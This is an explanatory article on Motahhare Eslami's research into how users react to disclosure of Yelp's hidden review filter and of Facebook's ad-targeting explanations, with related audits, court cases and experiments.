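# Motahhare Eslami on algorithmic transparency in Yelp's review filter and ad targeting

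## The two hidden systems and how they work

Motahhare Eslami is a computer scientist who studies how people understand and react to the algorithms behind the websites they use. She earned her doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and is now an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's profile *Motahhare Eslami*, she works there to make algorithmic systems accountable and help their users make informed decisions. Two of her papers examine what happens to users of two very different systems when someone discloses a hidden algorithm to them.

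In 2018, Motahhare Eslami, Sneha Krishna Kumaran, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios published *Communicating Algorithmic Process in Online Behavioral Advertising*, for which they showed 32 people why they were getting particular ads and what Facebook had inferred about them. *User Attitudes towards Algorithmic Opacity and Transparency in Online Reviewing Platforms* (2019) examines the software Yelp uses to set some customers' reviews aside. For that paper, Eslami and Karahalios worked with Kristen Vaccaro, Min Kyung Lee, Amit Elazari Bar On and Eric Gilbert to analyse forum posts by 242 Yelp users and interview 15 people.

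The question came out of Eslami's earlier research. A 2015 study found that many Facebook users did not know an algorithm chose the posts in their News Feed, and a 2016 follow-up collected the explanations people invent for how such feeds work. Learning about the algorithm surprised and worried Facebook users at first, but they did not consider it deceptive. Booking.com's rating system was more suspicious. Eslami and co-authors found in 2017 that it raised low hotel scores by as much as 37%, and some users who noticed began to warn about the bias in their own reviews. People who discover a hidden algorithm may therefore see it as harmless or as a trick, and the Yelp and advertising papers examine what disclosure does in each setting.

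### Two kinds of opacity

An algorithm has *opacity in existence* when users cannot tell from the interface that it is acting on them or their content. It has *opacity in operation* when users know that it exists but not how it decides. For example, a user who learns that Facebook ranks posts, but not how, now faces only the second kind of opacity.

The Yelp paper draws on the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who in 2016 identified three reasons algorithms are opaque. Companies keep their methods secret, partly to stop dishonest users from gaming them. Most users lack the technical knowledge to understand those methods. And some systems are so complex that even their developers struggle to explain why a given input led to a given output. Publishing the methods would address only the secrecy, though a plain-language explanation might help users who lack technical knowledge.

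Opacity about an algorithm's existence is easier to fix, at least in principle, because a label or notice on the screen could disclose it. Designers often leave the algorithm unmentioned because they want the interface to feel effortless, without intending to hide anything. Eslami and colleagues argue that this omission becomes deceptive once it appears deliberate.

People who cannot see how a system works still form what researchers call *folk theories*, informal explanations of its behavior that may be wrong but guide what people do. A Yelp reviewer who believes that short reviews disappear will write long ones, whether or not length makes any difference. Eslami and colleagues note from earlier research that some people overestimate how much data advertising algorithms collect and worry about their privacy as a result.

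### Yelp's review filter

Yelp, which started in San Francisco in 2004, publishes customers' reviews of restaurants, plumbers, dentists and other local businesses, and earns most of its money by selling advertising to such businesses. Each review gives a business one to five stars, which count towards its overall rating. Research cited in the Yelp paper found that an extra half star could raise a restaurant's chance of filling its seats by up to 49%. Owners therefore have a motive to praise their own businesses under false names, or to offer friends and customers discounts for favourable reviews, and competitors have a motive to get unfavourable ones posted. Yelp's main automatic defence against such reviews is its review filter, which it calls its recommendation software.

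When a user posts a review on Yelp, software evaluates it using hundreds of signals, according to the company's trust and safety report for 2024. Yelp groups these signals under quality, reliability and the user's activity on the site. It does not publish the full list or the weights, arguing that doing so would help cheats. *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness* (Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues, 2023) lists four considerations that Yelp does name: conflicts of interest, solicited reviews, reliability and usefulness.

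If the software recommends Ruth's review, it appears on the café's main page and counts towards the café's stars. If not, it becomes a *filtered review*, which Yelp moves to a separate "not currently recommended" page and leaves out of the rating. Any visitor can still read it by following a link at the foot of the café's page. Deletion is a separate process, in which Yelp's staff remove reviews that break the site's rules. Yelp says the sorting is entirely automatic and that no employee, business owner or reviewer can override it for a particular business, but outsiders do not have the access to the software they would need to test this.

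The effect on a small business can be large. If the café has six reviews, four with five stars and two with one star, its average is about 3.7. If the filter removes two of the five-star reviews, the average drops to 3.0. A business can suffer even if its average stays the same. NBC Los Angeles reported on a plastering firm with 49 reviews, all with five stars. Yelp showed nine of them on its main page and put the other 40 behind the link. One of the owners said that each new review stayed up for two or three days and then disappeared.

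A filtered review is not necessarily fake. The Yelp paper describes the filter as catching inauthentic reviews, but Yelp's own description also includes reviews that the software rates as merely less useful. Ruth's honest two-sentence review could fall into that group. She is also new to the site, which seems to count against a reviewer. Singhal and colleagues compared about 707,000 recommended reviews with about 178,000 filtered ones and found that reviews by people with fewer friends and fewer earlier reviews on Yelp were more likely to be filtered. The pattern held after they accounted for each review's length, spelling, sentiment and estimated likelihood of being fake. This correlation, in data collected from outside Yelp, does not prove that the software counts friends, because some other signal associated with active accounts could produce the same result.

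Yelp can also reclassify a review after its first decision. Amos, Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Reviews in Motion*, compared reviews of 201 Chicago-area businesses collected in 2020 with a copy that other researchers had made in 2012. Among reviews still on the site eight years later, 41.3% of those filtered in 2012 had become recommended, while only 3.9% of those recommended in 2012 had become filtered. They interpret this as a sign that Yelp leans towards filtering at first and corrects itself later. Reviews changed class much less often over shorter periods. In a larger set of Chicago reviews, checked eight times in eleven months, fewer than 1% changed class, though two did so five times.

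In the same study, Amos and colleagues conclude that classifications follow the author. In 1,175 cases, an author with several reviews had one of them reclassified, and in 924 of those cases all of the author's reviews ended up in the same class. For Ruth, this would mean that the classification of her café review depends less on its two sentences than on whether she keeps using Yelp.

### What a logged-in author saw

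A reviewer may never learn that Yelp has filtered her review. When Eslami and colleagues examined the site for their 2019 paper, a logged-in reviewer saw her own filtered review among the recommended ones on the business's main page. Everyone else had to go to a separate page to find it. To discover that it had been filtered, she had to log out, or log in as someone else, and then look for it.

This display is the paper's central example of opacity in existence. The criticism is limited to the interface, since Yelp wrote about the filter on its blog and anyone who found the link could read the filtered reviews. The interface misled the review's author, who had the most reason to check. The plasterers could see reviews disappear from their page because they had not written them, but the customers who had written them would, on this design, still have seen them there.

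It is unclear whether Yelp still shows filtered reviews to their authors this way in 2026. The company's descriptions of its software for 2024 and 2025 cover the separate page and the effect on ratings but not what a logged-in author sees, and no later study settles the point. The criticism is best read as applying to the site as it was when the paper came out.

Such a display could mislead many people. Yelp counts about 22 million reviews contributed in 2025. Its software recommended about 70% of them and filtered out 17%, or some 3.7 million, as not recommended. Staff removed another 11%, including reviews that disappeared when Yelp closed the accounts behind them, and reviewers deleted the remaining 2%. Roughly one in five of the reviews still on the site was therefore in the filter. These shares describe the reviews' status when Yelp counted them, and some reviews will have changed status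 since.

Yelp reported that it recommended 78% of about 21 million reviews for 2024, so the recommended share fell by eight percentage points in a year. Yelp says that during 2025 it adjusted the software to catch more reviews that lacked detail or came from people with undisclosed ties to the business. It also says its systems filtered out nearly half a million reviews that looked AI-generated. Those were about 2% of the year's total, too few to explain the fall on their own.

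### Behavioural advertising

The second system, *behavioural advertising*, uses records of what people do online to choose which ads to show them. It involves the user, the advertiser, and a platform, such as Facebook, that holds the data and acts as an intermediary between them.

Ruth is again the example. Over a few weeks, she reads articles about trail running, follows a running club on Facebook and shops online for a fishing rod for her father's birthday. Each of these acts can leave a record with a company that sells advertising.

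An algorithm turns the records into an *inferred profile*, the interests and traits that the advertising system attributes to her. Ruth's now correctly includes running, but it also wrongly includes fishing, because the record of a rod bought as a gift looks much the same as the record of one she bought for herself. Platforms usually don't show users these profiles. Facebook was a partial exception at the time of the 2018 study, because a user could open "Manage Your Ad Preferences" and see a list of the interests the company had attributed to her. Eslami and colleagues call this page the Algorithm View.

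The advertiser, a shop that sells running shoes, then opens Facebook's tool for creating ads and chooses its audience from menus of demographic traits, interests and behaviours. It selects women between 25 and 44 who live nearby and are interested in running. The shop has never heard of Ruth, but her inferred profile places her in that group.

Before the ad appears in her feed, the platform's software makes one more selection. An audience may contain far more people than the shop can afford to reach, so the software picks which of them see the ad. This stage can introduce its own bias. Singhal and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ali and co-authors, which found that Facebook's delivery of ads was skewed.

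Last, Ruth may get an *ad explanation*, a statement from the platform or the advertiser of why she is seeing this ad. She has to look for it behind a small icon or a link with wording such as "Why am I seeing this ad?" If she clicks, she might read that the shop wants to reach people who are interested in running. This is true, but it leaves out the articles and the running club from which the system inferred her interest, the mistaken entry about fishing, and the platform's choice to show the ad to her and not to the next runner on the list.

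Ruth's position here differs from her position on Yelp, because she can see that the item in her feed is an ad, and a link beside it offers a reason. But she cannot tell by looking whether anyone chose it for her, since an ad for running shoes looks the same when a shop shows it to everybody. Some people in the 2018 study did not know that companies tailored ads to their behaviour, and the interviewers had to explain the practice before going on. Those who did know that the system existed still could not see how it worked. Advertisers could see more of this than users could. According to the paper, the tool in which an advertiser builds an audience often reveals more about how the system works than anything a platform writes for its users.

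## How Yelp users reacted to a filter they could not see

Yelp users wrote thousands of posts about the review filter on the site's discussion forums. To study them, Eslami and colleagues used Google to search Yelp's site for "review filtering algorithm" and took the ten highest-ranked forum pages that discussed the filter's secrecy and its possible bias or deception. Because the filter changes over time, they added three top-ranked pages for each year the first ten did not cover. This gave them 458 posts written by 242 people between 2010 and 2017.

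The researchers separated opinions about the filter from opinions about its secrecy. For instance, a person might be glad that Yelp filters reviews but object that it hides the filtering from reviewers. The counts below also include 15 other Yelp users they interviewed, and the brackets divide each total into forum users and interviewees. One person can appear in several rows.

| Subject of the opinion | Questioned it | Defended it |
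|---|---|---|
| Hiding the filter's existence | 24 (12 + 12) | 0 |
| Having a filter at all | 33 (25 + 8) | 32 (31 + 1) |
| Hiding how the filter works | 19 (12 + 7) | 4 (4 + 0) |
| How the filter works | 60 (50 + 10) | 23 (23 + 0) |

Users were almost evenly split overall on whether Yelp should have a filter, but forum users and interviewees leaned in opposite directions. Forum users tended to defend it, citing competitors' fake reviews and restaurants that gave discounts in return for reviews. Interviewees, most of whom had only just learned of the filter, opposed it by eight to one. Opponents in both groups said they would rather read every review and judge for themselves, and some called the filter censorship.

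Nobody defended hiding the filter's existence, although many people on the same forum pages took Yelp's side, including four who wanted its methods kept secret so that cheats could not exploit them. This suggests that people can accept a filter, and even not knowing how it works, while still expecting the site to tell them it is there. One forum user would have had no real problem with filtered reviews if Yelp had put them near the top of the page, beside the others.

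The lack of anyone defending the concealment is weaker evidence about Yelp users in general. Only 12 of the 242 forum users objected to it, on pages the researchers had picked partly because people there discussed deception. Someone who saw nothing wrong with the display had little reason to post. The other 12 objectors were interviewees, and a researcher had raised the subject with them first. Even a random sample of 24 people with an opinion could miss a minority. If 12% of users defended the concealment, about one such sample in twenty would contain no defender. Some of the filter's supporters may also have thought that Yelp was hiding nothing, since one of them asked the complainers whether they had read the company's blog posts about the filter.

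### Who took which side

Eslami and colleagues sorted 150 users by overall stance. The 69 challengers only criticised the filter or its secrecy, the 61 defenders only defended them, and the other 20 users did both. The researchers compared these stances with 13 measures of activity on users' Yelp profiles, such as how many reviews and friends they had. They also recorded whether each user owned a business on Yelp and whether the user had "elite" status, which Yelp gives to active reviewers.

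Elite status had the strongest correlation with defending the filter (0.586), followed by the number of reviews (0.460). Business owners tended to be critics (-0.227). Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for, so elite status accounts for about a third of the variance in stance, the number of reviews for about a fifth, and business ownership for about 5%. These shares cannot be added together because they overlap, as elite members also tend to write many reviews.

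Elite members had reasons to like the filter. Forum users said that it rarely hid elite members' reviews, and Yelp invited these members to gatherings with free food and drink. Some elite members wrote "we" when they answered complaints about the company. Business owners, however, said that the filter cost them income by hiding favourable reviews.

The study compared people at one point in time, so it doesn't establish that activity on Yelp makes people approve of the filter. Eslami and colleagues suggest that active users come to understand the site better by experimenting with it. But people who already like Yelp may write more reviews, and people whose reviews keep disappearing may give up, so that the long-standing users who remain are mostly those whose reviews were rarely filtered. Some forum users called writing reviews a waste of time because theirs kept disappearing.

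### Showing people their own filtered reviews

Most forum users already knew about the filter, so the researchers also needed people who did not. They chose three American cities at random and five businesses in each, then looked for people who had reviewed one of those businesses and had a filtered review of any business. After they had messaged 134 users, Yelp asked them to stop because it regarded the messages as promotional. They continued recruiting with flyers and online advertisements, and ended up with 15 participants aged 18 to 84, nine of whom had at least one filtered review.

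For the interviews, the researchers built a tool called ReVeal, which checked the page code of a person's public Yelp profile for reviews tagged "filtered" and gave those reviews a grey background. Before using it, the interviewer asked each participant with a filtered review to log in and find that review on the business's page, where it appeared at the top of the recommended reviews. One person guessed that Yelp had put the review first because it was so good. The interviewer then asked each participant whether other people would see the review in the same place, and showed them where it really was.

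Participants without a filtered review looked up one of their other reviews instead, and the interviewer asked them whether a review might ever fail to appear. All participants then compared a business's filtered and recommended reviews, suggested why Yelp had separated them, and said whether they would write differently in future.

Twelve of the 15 participants had not known that the filter existed. Six said they would start *writing for the algorithm*, adding photographs, more detail or simply more words so that the filter would let their reviews through. Seven said they would use Yelp less or leave it, and some of them mentioned Google or TripAdvisor as alternatives. The two groups share at least one participant, P3, who planned to write "for the algorithm as my audience" but would also probably stop using Yelp.

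Eslami and colleagues conclude that transparency changed users' attitudes, but their interviews show only that people who went through this demonstration said they would act differently. The study had no control group, so it cannot show how many participants would have said the same after talking about Yelp for as long without seeing ReVeal. The interviewer also asked participants directly whether they would change how they wrote, which may have prompted some to say yes. The researchers acknowledge that they recorded only intentions, not what participants later did.

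Within a few minutes of an interview, a participant with a filtered review could also learn that Yelp had a filter, that it had rejected their review, and that the site had displayed the review as if nothing had happened. Any of these discoveries might make someone want to leave. One participant objected to the rejection, complaining about spending time and effort on something nobody would see, while another complained of being tricked.

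Whether concealment or rejection causes most of the anger matters to anyone deciding what Yelp should disclose. A clear notice beside a filtered review might drive away few reviewers if the main cause is concealment, but it would still drive people away if it is rejection. An experiment could separate the two by telling one group only that a filter exists, telling a second that it had caught their reviews, and telling a third the same while also showing them the misleading display. It would then need to track what all three groups posted over the next few months.

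### How well users' theories hold up

The interviewees who planned to write longer reviews were acting on a folk theory, and forum users had many others. In all, 87 users tried to work out how the filter chose reviews. The most popular explanation, which 66 of them offered, was that Yelp trusts people who are active on the site. Of these, 41 mentioned the number of reviews a person had written, 26 the number of friends and 24 a complete profile. Another 37 users, a group that overlapped with the 66, pointed to the review itself. They thought the filter caught extreme praise or condemnation (24), reviews without detail (15) or short reviews (11), and some gave more than one of these reasons.

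Later evidence fits the activity theory well. In the audit by Singhal and colleagues, recommended reviews came from users with a median of 24 reviews and 21 friends, while filtered reviews came from users with a median of two reviews and no friends. Yelp had also given users grounds for the theory. The Ninth Circuit's 2014 federal appeals ruling in *Levitt v. Yelp! Inc*, a case brought by business owners, quotes Yelp's website as explaining that the system "decides how established a particular reviewer is" from that person's involvement on the site.

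Experience seems to help beginners most. Singhal and colleagues divided their data into quarters by the number of reviews each author had written. In the lowest quarter, one more review was associated with nearly double the odds of a recommendation. In the next quarter, it was associated with about 16% higher odds, and in the top quarter with almost no difference. The evidence on friends is less consistent. Across all the data, having more friends was associated with slightly higher odds, but in the second-lowest quarter by number of friends, it was associated with lower odds. A new reviewer like Ruth would probably do better to write a few more reviews than to add friends, if either would help.

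Even the figures on experience do not prove that writing more reviews gets a person's reviews out of the filter, because Singhal and colleagues counted each person's reviews after Yelp had classified them. If filtering discourages beginners, as forum users said it did, people whose reviews were filtered would have written few reviews partly because of the filter.

The theory about extreme reviews also has some support. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, studied restaurant reviews on Yelp and found that the filter had caught roughly 16% of them. These tended to be more extreme than the rest, in either direction. The filter might respond to extreme ratings directly, or it might detect fake reviewers in other ways and catch extreme reviews because those reviewers tend to write them.

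Singhal and colleagues' results don't show whether longer reviews would help the interviewees. Across all their data, the estimated effect of each additional character rounds to zero at three decimal places, but a very small effect per character can still matter over a whole review. For example, an estimate of 0.0004 would also round to zero, yet 500 extra characters would then raise the odds of a recommendation by about 22%. The direction of the effect is also unclear, because the rounded estimate has a minus sign for the data as a whole but is positive for the most experienced authors.

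Experienced forum users often advised newcomers to keep writing and wait. Data from Amos and colleagues support this advice better over eight years than over eleven months. In their eight-year comparison, 41.3% of surviving filtered reviews had become recommended. In their Chicago data, fewer than 4% of the roughly 154,000 reviews that were in the filter when first seen ended up recommended during the eleven-month study. Newer reviews were more likely than old ones to switch repeatedly between filtered and recommended. Neither comparison tested whether a reviewer's further activity caused a change, and Yelp may have overhauled its software during the eight years.

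One forum user, whose trade brought in few customers, had struggled to get three reviews and found all of them in the filter. Amos and colleagues offer some support for this kind of complaint from small businesses, since businesses with more reviews in the 2020 data tended to have a smaller share of them filtered. Losing the same share also does more harm to a business with three reviews than to one with 300.

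### Did Yelp punish businesses that refused to advertise?

The most serious theory on the forums was that Yelp hid favourable reviews of businesses that would not buy advertising. Several owners said their reviews began to disappear soon after they turned down a Yelp salesperson. Ten users replied that advertising had nothing to do with the filtering.

Eslami and colleagues describe nearly 700 accusations of this kind once as reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, and once as lawsuits. They were complaints to the FTC. The figure goes back to Delaware (2012), a public records request that Robert Delaware made through MuckRock, a website that helps people file such requests and publishes the results. The FTC replied that it had sent him a disc with 685 complaints. The paper adds that courts had dismissed all the lawsuits, which could lead readers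 to think that courts had rejected hundreds of accusations against Yelp, when no court had considered these complaints.

According to MuckRock's *Read nearly 700 FTC complaints regarding Yelp*, the most common accusation was that Yelp traded favourable reviews for money. Owners said that Yelp offered them advertising for $300 to $350 a month and that they lost good reviews when they refused. One complaint alleged that 42 of a business's 47 reviews had disappeared. Other complaints were about wrong addresses or businesses that Yelp had listed as closed, so not all of the nearly 700 alleged extortion.

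Complaints continued, and by April 2014 the FTC had disclosed more than 2,000, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Curry v. Yelp, Inc* (2017). Vince Sollitto, a Yelp vice president, said in CNNMoney's *Yelp* (2015) that most of the complaints arose because owners disliked their reviews. The FTC spent nearly a year examining the filter and what Yelp's sales staff said about it. Yelp announced in the Los Angeles Times' *Yelp says FTC has ended 2nd inquiry into its practices, software* (2015) that the FTC had then closed the inquiry without taking action. The FTC declined to comment, so its reasons are unknown.

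The owners' accounts in *Levitt* show why the suspicion was so persuasive. Boris Levitt, a furniture restorer, said that several five-star reviews disappeared two days after he refused to advertise, and that his rating fell from 4.5 stars to 3.5. Tracy Chan, a dentist, said that she lost nine five-star reviews within days of refusing, and that her rating fell from five stars to three. She then bought advertising, and her rating soon rose to four.

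Reclassification could produce some of these sequences by chance. Amos and colleagues found one business that rose from 3.5 stars to 4.5 after Yelp reclassified some of its reviews, and another that fell from 2.5 to 1. If Yelp's staff call many businesses while ratings are changing like this, some ratings will drop just after an owner says no. But Chan also said that a salesperson had offered to hide or bury her bad reviews, which coincidence would not explain.

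A comparison of many businesses is a better test than any one owner's experience. Eslami and colleagues report that Luca and Zervas found no significant difference between the ratings of advertisers' and non-advertisers' filtered reviews. If Yelp routinely hid good reviews of businesses that refused to pay, their filtered reviews should have been more favourable. The result is good evidence against such a general policy, at least for restaurants, but it is less informative about a few rogue salespeople or a penalty that lasted only a few weeks after a refused call.

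The courts never established whether Yelp had manipulated the reviews. The trial court dismissed *Levitt* without a trial, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2014. It held that manipulating reviews to sell advertising, "assuming it occurred", would not be extortion. To prove extortion by economic threats, the owners had to show either that they already had a right to be free of the harm or that Yelp had no right to charge for what it was selling. Chan had no right to have favourable reviews appear on Yelp, and Yelp was entitled to sell advertising. The judges also found that the complaint contained too few facts to make it plausible that Yelp had written negative reviews itself.

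The ruling was about one legal theory, and Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Knocks Down Unfair Competition Case Against Yelp* notes that the court left open whether another claim could cover the alleged conduct. One forum user argued that the filter must be unbiased because no lawsuit over advertising had succeeded. *Levitt* cannot support that argument, because the owners would have lost even if everything they said about their favourable reviews had been true.

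Eslami and colleagues think Yelp could calm such fears by showing owners their rating both with and without the filtered reviews. They call this *transparency in impact*, because it shows people how an algorithm's decisions affect them. The owner of Ruth's café would see 3.0 stars with the filter and about 3.7 without it. This would show how much the filter had lowered the café's rating, but not whether refusing to advertise had anything to do with it. To judge that, the owner would need both ratings for many other businesses and a record of which ones paid Yelp.

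## How people judged explanations of targeted ads

Many advertisers already offered explanations of their ads, whereas Yelp did not tell reviewers on the page that it had filtered their reviews. Eslami and colleagues could therefore ask people in their 2018 study what they thought of real explanations and what they would have written instead.

The researchers recruited participants through Craigslist, a classified-ads website, in and around San Francisco. They chose 32 people from 207 replies. The participants were aged 18 to 64 and included a hair stylist, a driver and a mechanic. The researchers tried to match the American population in gender, age, education, ethnicity and income, but only one participant had no education beyond high school. Each person received $60 for a session of one and a half to three hours.

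The sessions had three stages. Participants first looked at ads on their own phones or computers and read explanations from at least five advertisers. They then opened their inferred profiles on Facebook. Finally, they used Facebook's tool for advertisers to target an ad at people like themselves. They wrote their ideal explanation of an ad after the first stage and again after the third, when they knew exactly why the ad would reach its audience because they had just chosen the targeting factors.

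### What participants wanted to read

Only five of the 32 participants had known that ad explanations existed, and most of the explanations they read in the study disappointed the group. Vague explanations confused 20 participants. One such explanation attributed an ad to interests inferred from browsing but named neither the interests nor the websites. One participant objected that it "just tells you how they do it for every ad". Six suspected advertisers of being vague on purpose and trusted them less for it. Most participants (22) preferred specific explanations, such as one that named a website they had visited, their age range and their location.

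One popular explanation gave an interest in personal finance, an age range and a location, but not the pages or clicks behind the supposed interest. When interviewers asked whether anything was missing, participants said this was enough.

Even clear explanations could seem impersonal, which 24 participants disliked. One woman, told she was seeing an ad because a friend was looking at fashion, called the reasoning "mumbo jumbo". Another had selected both "people between ages 20-30" and "millennial" when choosing her audience, but she put only "millennial" in her explanation because she took some pride in being one.

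Eleven participants wrote explanations that read like advertisements, such as one that went from the reader's interest in fashion to a new collection of summer dresses. Eslami and colleagues suggest that advertisers could build explanations into their ads in this way, which might increase trust. The idea would suit advertisers, and Google was one of the study's funders. Users would benefit less if advertisers gave the most flattering reason instead of the one that mattered most in the targeting.

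### Why some explanations felt creepy

Both vague and specific explanations could seem creepy to the people interviewed. Seven participants found vague explanations creepy, partly because the wording let them imagine something worse. One thought that advertisers had read her email and were avoiding saying so. Four others found it creepy when an explanation mentioned the exact products they had looked at. A participant was also alarmed to get an ad because close friends had birthdays coming up, and wondered how the advertiser could know.

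People left such details out of their own explanations too. After the first stage, a man who had owned five earlier Samsung Galaxy phones explained an ad for the newest one by saying he was loyal to the brand. He did not want the advertiser to list his purchases with their dates. At that point he was only guessing at why he got the ad, so he might also have left details out for fear of being wrong.

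The second writing task removed that possibility. One participant, P5, aimed an ad at people who were young, liked music, had a certain income and rented their homes. His explanation mentioned youth and music but not income or renting. He accepted that an advertiser might know those things about him, but he didn't want to be told. Someone who received his explanation would probably find it clear and inoffensive, but they wouldn't learn that the advertiser had also selected them by income, which could matter a good deal if the ad were for a loan.

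### Who cared about explanations

Interest in explanations depended on how useful people found ads. Five participants often found ads useful and eight rarely did, and neither group cared much why they were seeing one. The first group would look at an appealing product anyway, and the second ignored ads. The 19 who sometimes found ads useful were more receptive to explanations.

Nine participants worried about what advertisers did with their data. Eslami and colleagues conclude that explanations mattered most to people who disliked advertising, mainly because of such worries. This is hard to reconcile with the indifference of those who rarely found ads useful, unless the two groups contained different people, and the researchers do not report how much the groups overlapped. With so few participants, the finding is best treated as a hypothesis for larger studies to test.

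### From authority to disillusionment

None of the participants had ever seen their inferred profile. Before they opened it, 12 expressed a strong belief in what the paper calls *algorithmic authority*, the idea that an algorithm is perceptive and powerful, so its output is probably right. One of them said, "their robots know me".

The profiles contained many mistakes, but 23 participants at first tried to justify them. One man could not think why Facebook had listed Minneapolis among his interests, then decided it must be because he liked the musician Prince, who was from there. Fourteen assumed they must have done something to produce an interest they did not recognise. Seven blamed themselves for giving Facebook too little information, or the wrong kind.

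Participants found it harder to make such excuses as they saw more errors. Facebook had listed "Wednesdays" and "tears" as interests, and had missed one participant's serious interest in photography. Another participant was puzzled by "kayaking" until they remembered having the app for Kayak, a travel comparison site. By the end, 26 participants had experienced what Eslami and colleagues call *algorithm disillusionment*, the discovery that the algorithm was less perceptive than they had thought.

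A wrong label could please the person it described, so people's satisfaction with a profile is a poor measure of its accuracy. One 30-year-old found that Facebook had wrongly classed her as a baby boomer. She guessed that she had come across as a mature, business-minded woman, and was happy with that. A man who bought every new gadget, however, was angry to be called a late adopter of technology.

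Only 12 people had expressed strong belief in the algorithm beforehand, so at least 14 of the 26 who were disillusioned had not. These people may have held the belief without mentioning it, or they may have expected little from the algorithm and seen nothing to change their minds. The study therefore doesn't show that all 26 went from faith to doubt. It ended with the interview, and Eslami and colleagues say that later work would have to establish whether disillusionment lasts and whether it changes what people do.

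They nevertheless see disillusionment as healthy. People who think advertising algorithms know everything may be frightened of them, and seeing the algorithms make mistakes could ease that fear. This is plausible to the extent that the fear comes from overestimating the algorithms' accuracy.

But an inaccurate profile can still affect the person it describes, and learning about the errors is not much comfort to someone affected by them. An advertiser who wants to reach or avoid baby boomers will act on the label whether or not it is true. If the ad is for a job or an apartment, a mistaken label could keep someone from seeing it. One participant thought Facebook had taken them for a heavy drinker, and a person in that position might get more ads for alcohol.

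The reassurance also depends on how much of the profile people can see. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues checked the profile pages of 35 Facebook users every day, compared them with the explanations attached to those users' ads, and found that the pages were incomplete. For 24 of the users, the explanations included a total of 205 attributes that the researchers never saw on the profile pages, although a few may have been listed briefly between checks.

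The page also left out everything Facebook got from data brokers, companies that compile and sell information such as people's purchases and finances. Brokers supplied nearly half of the attributes advertisers could choose from in the United States. Facebook said it had deliberately omitted these attributes because it had not collected the data itself. A user who laughed at "Wednesdays" could not tell from the page whether a broker's estimate of their savings was also wrong.

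### Whether a satisfying explanation is true

Eslami and colleagues warn that an explanation can satisfy users even if it is misleading or completely false. Researchers cannot detect this through interviews, since participants have no way of knowing how an advertiser targeted them. Eslami's team recommends combining user studies with audits, in which investigators test the system itself.

Andreou and coauthors did such an audit by becoming advertisers. They recruited 35 colleagues and relatives, whose browsers recorded 26,173 ads with their explanations. They then ran 135 ad campaigns aimed at the same people, 96 of which reached at least one person in the group. Because they had set the targeting themselves, they could compare it with what Facebook told the recipients.

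In 79 of these, the researchers had required each recipient to have two or three particular attributes. Facebook's explanations never gave more than one. When the attributes were of the same type, such as two interests, Facebook always gave the one shared by the most users. For an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), it mentioned video games. The most common attribute is usually the least informative, because it narrows the audience least.

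An advertiser could exploit this pattern by adding a harmless attribute that almost everyone has. Quartz gave the example of an advertiser who targets people in New York but excludes African Americans. Recipients would presumably learn only that the advertiser wanted to reach New Yorkers.

Some explanations also suggested reasons that did not exist. Andreou and colleagues ran 65 campaigns without choosing a location, yet every explanation said the advertiser may want to reach people in the recipient's location. They call these explanations misleading but not strictly incorrect, because Facebook used the word "may". They did not think Facebook intended to mislead.

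Facebook told Quartz that, in its own research, people consistently preferred to see a few reasons. The 2018 interviews support this, since participants were content with an explanation that gave three factors, and P5 cut the factors in his own explanation from four to two. But a preference for short explanations doesn't justify choosing the least revealing reason. Facebook could have shown the rarest attribute in the same space.

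### What disclosure does to interest in the product

One of Eslami's participants thought transparency could help advertisers sell things. Marketing researchers Kim, Barasz and John tested that idea in experiments published in 2019 as *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*. They put the explanation beside the ad, where people did not have to look for it.

In one experiment, 449 people browsed a list of films and then saw an ad for an online bookshop. Some read that the ad was based on their clicks on the same website, some that it was based on their clicks on another website, and the rest saw no explanation. On a seven-point scale, average interest in the shop was 3.87 without an explanation and 3.56 when the clicks came from the same site, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Average interest was 2.83 when the clicks came from another site. That was about 24% lower than in the other groups,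 which The Intercept described as people being about 24% less likely to be interested. The figure does not directly measure how many would have bought a book.

A second experiment, with 348 people, compared ad explanations that cited information users had stated about themselves with ones that cited information the company had inferred. Average interest in an online art gallery was 3.10 with stated information, 2.96 with no explanation and 2.52 with inferred information. The two messages were equally vague, so vagueness cannot explain the difference. People seem to care about how a company learned a fact about them as well as how precisely it repeats it, which helps explain the "creepy" reactions in the 2018 interviews.

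Kim and colleagues attribute the drop in interest to privacy concerns outweighing the appeal of a personalised ad. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the drop itself, because the paper reports the same estimate and standard error for the explanation in three separate experiments, which may be a copying mistake.

Disclosure raised click rates in two field tests on shopping sites where members of loyalty schemes spend their points. On one site, with 9,079 users, changing the heading "Recommended" to "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" raised the average click rate on the suggested products from about 0.09 to 0.10. On the other, with 1,862 users, a heading that referred to what users had shared with the company raised the rate from 0.08 to 0.12. The researchers think this worked because members trusted the companies, but they did not vary trust in these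 tests, and both headings also disclosed practices that people find acceptable. The results give a company reason to explain its ads when people would accept the practice disclosed, and not to explain them when it has tracked people across the web.

### When people want an explanation

The 2018 participants read explanations because researchers had asked them to. In *When and Why Do People Want Ad Targeting Explanations?* (2023), Lee, Logas and colleagues studied people during their ordinary browsing. For four weeks, 60 people used a browser extension that picked out ads they had just seen, up to six times a day, and asked whether they wanted to know why they had been targeted. They said yes for 1,281 of 4,251 ads, or 30%.

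Surprise best predicted whether people wanted an explanation. Each extra point on a five-point scale of how unexpected an ad seemed was associated with about 3.3 times the odds of wanting one, and each extra point for creepiness with about 1.6 times the odds. The researchers described every ad as targeted, though some would not have been, so the 30% may include curiosity about untargeted ads.

Lee and colleagues' result on privacy appears to contradict the 2018 study. In one of their statistical models, people with greater privacy concerns were less likely to want explanations, perhaps because they already knew more about targeting. The effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for reactions to each ad. The privacy scores are also odd. Ten questions, each answered on a seven-point scale, should give totals from 10 to 70, so the average of 16.6 would mean that participants had hardly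 any privacy concerns. If low scores stood for high concern, the result would point the other way and agree with the earlier interviews. The paper does not make clear which reading is right, so it is weak evidence against the interviews.

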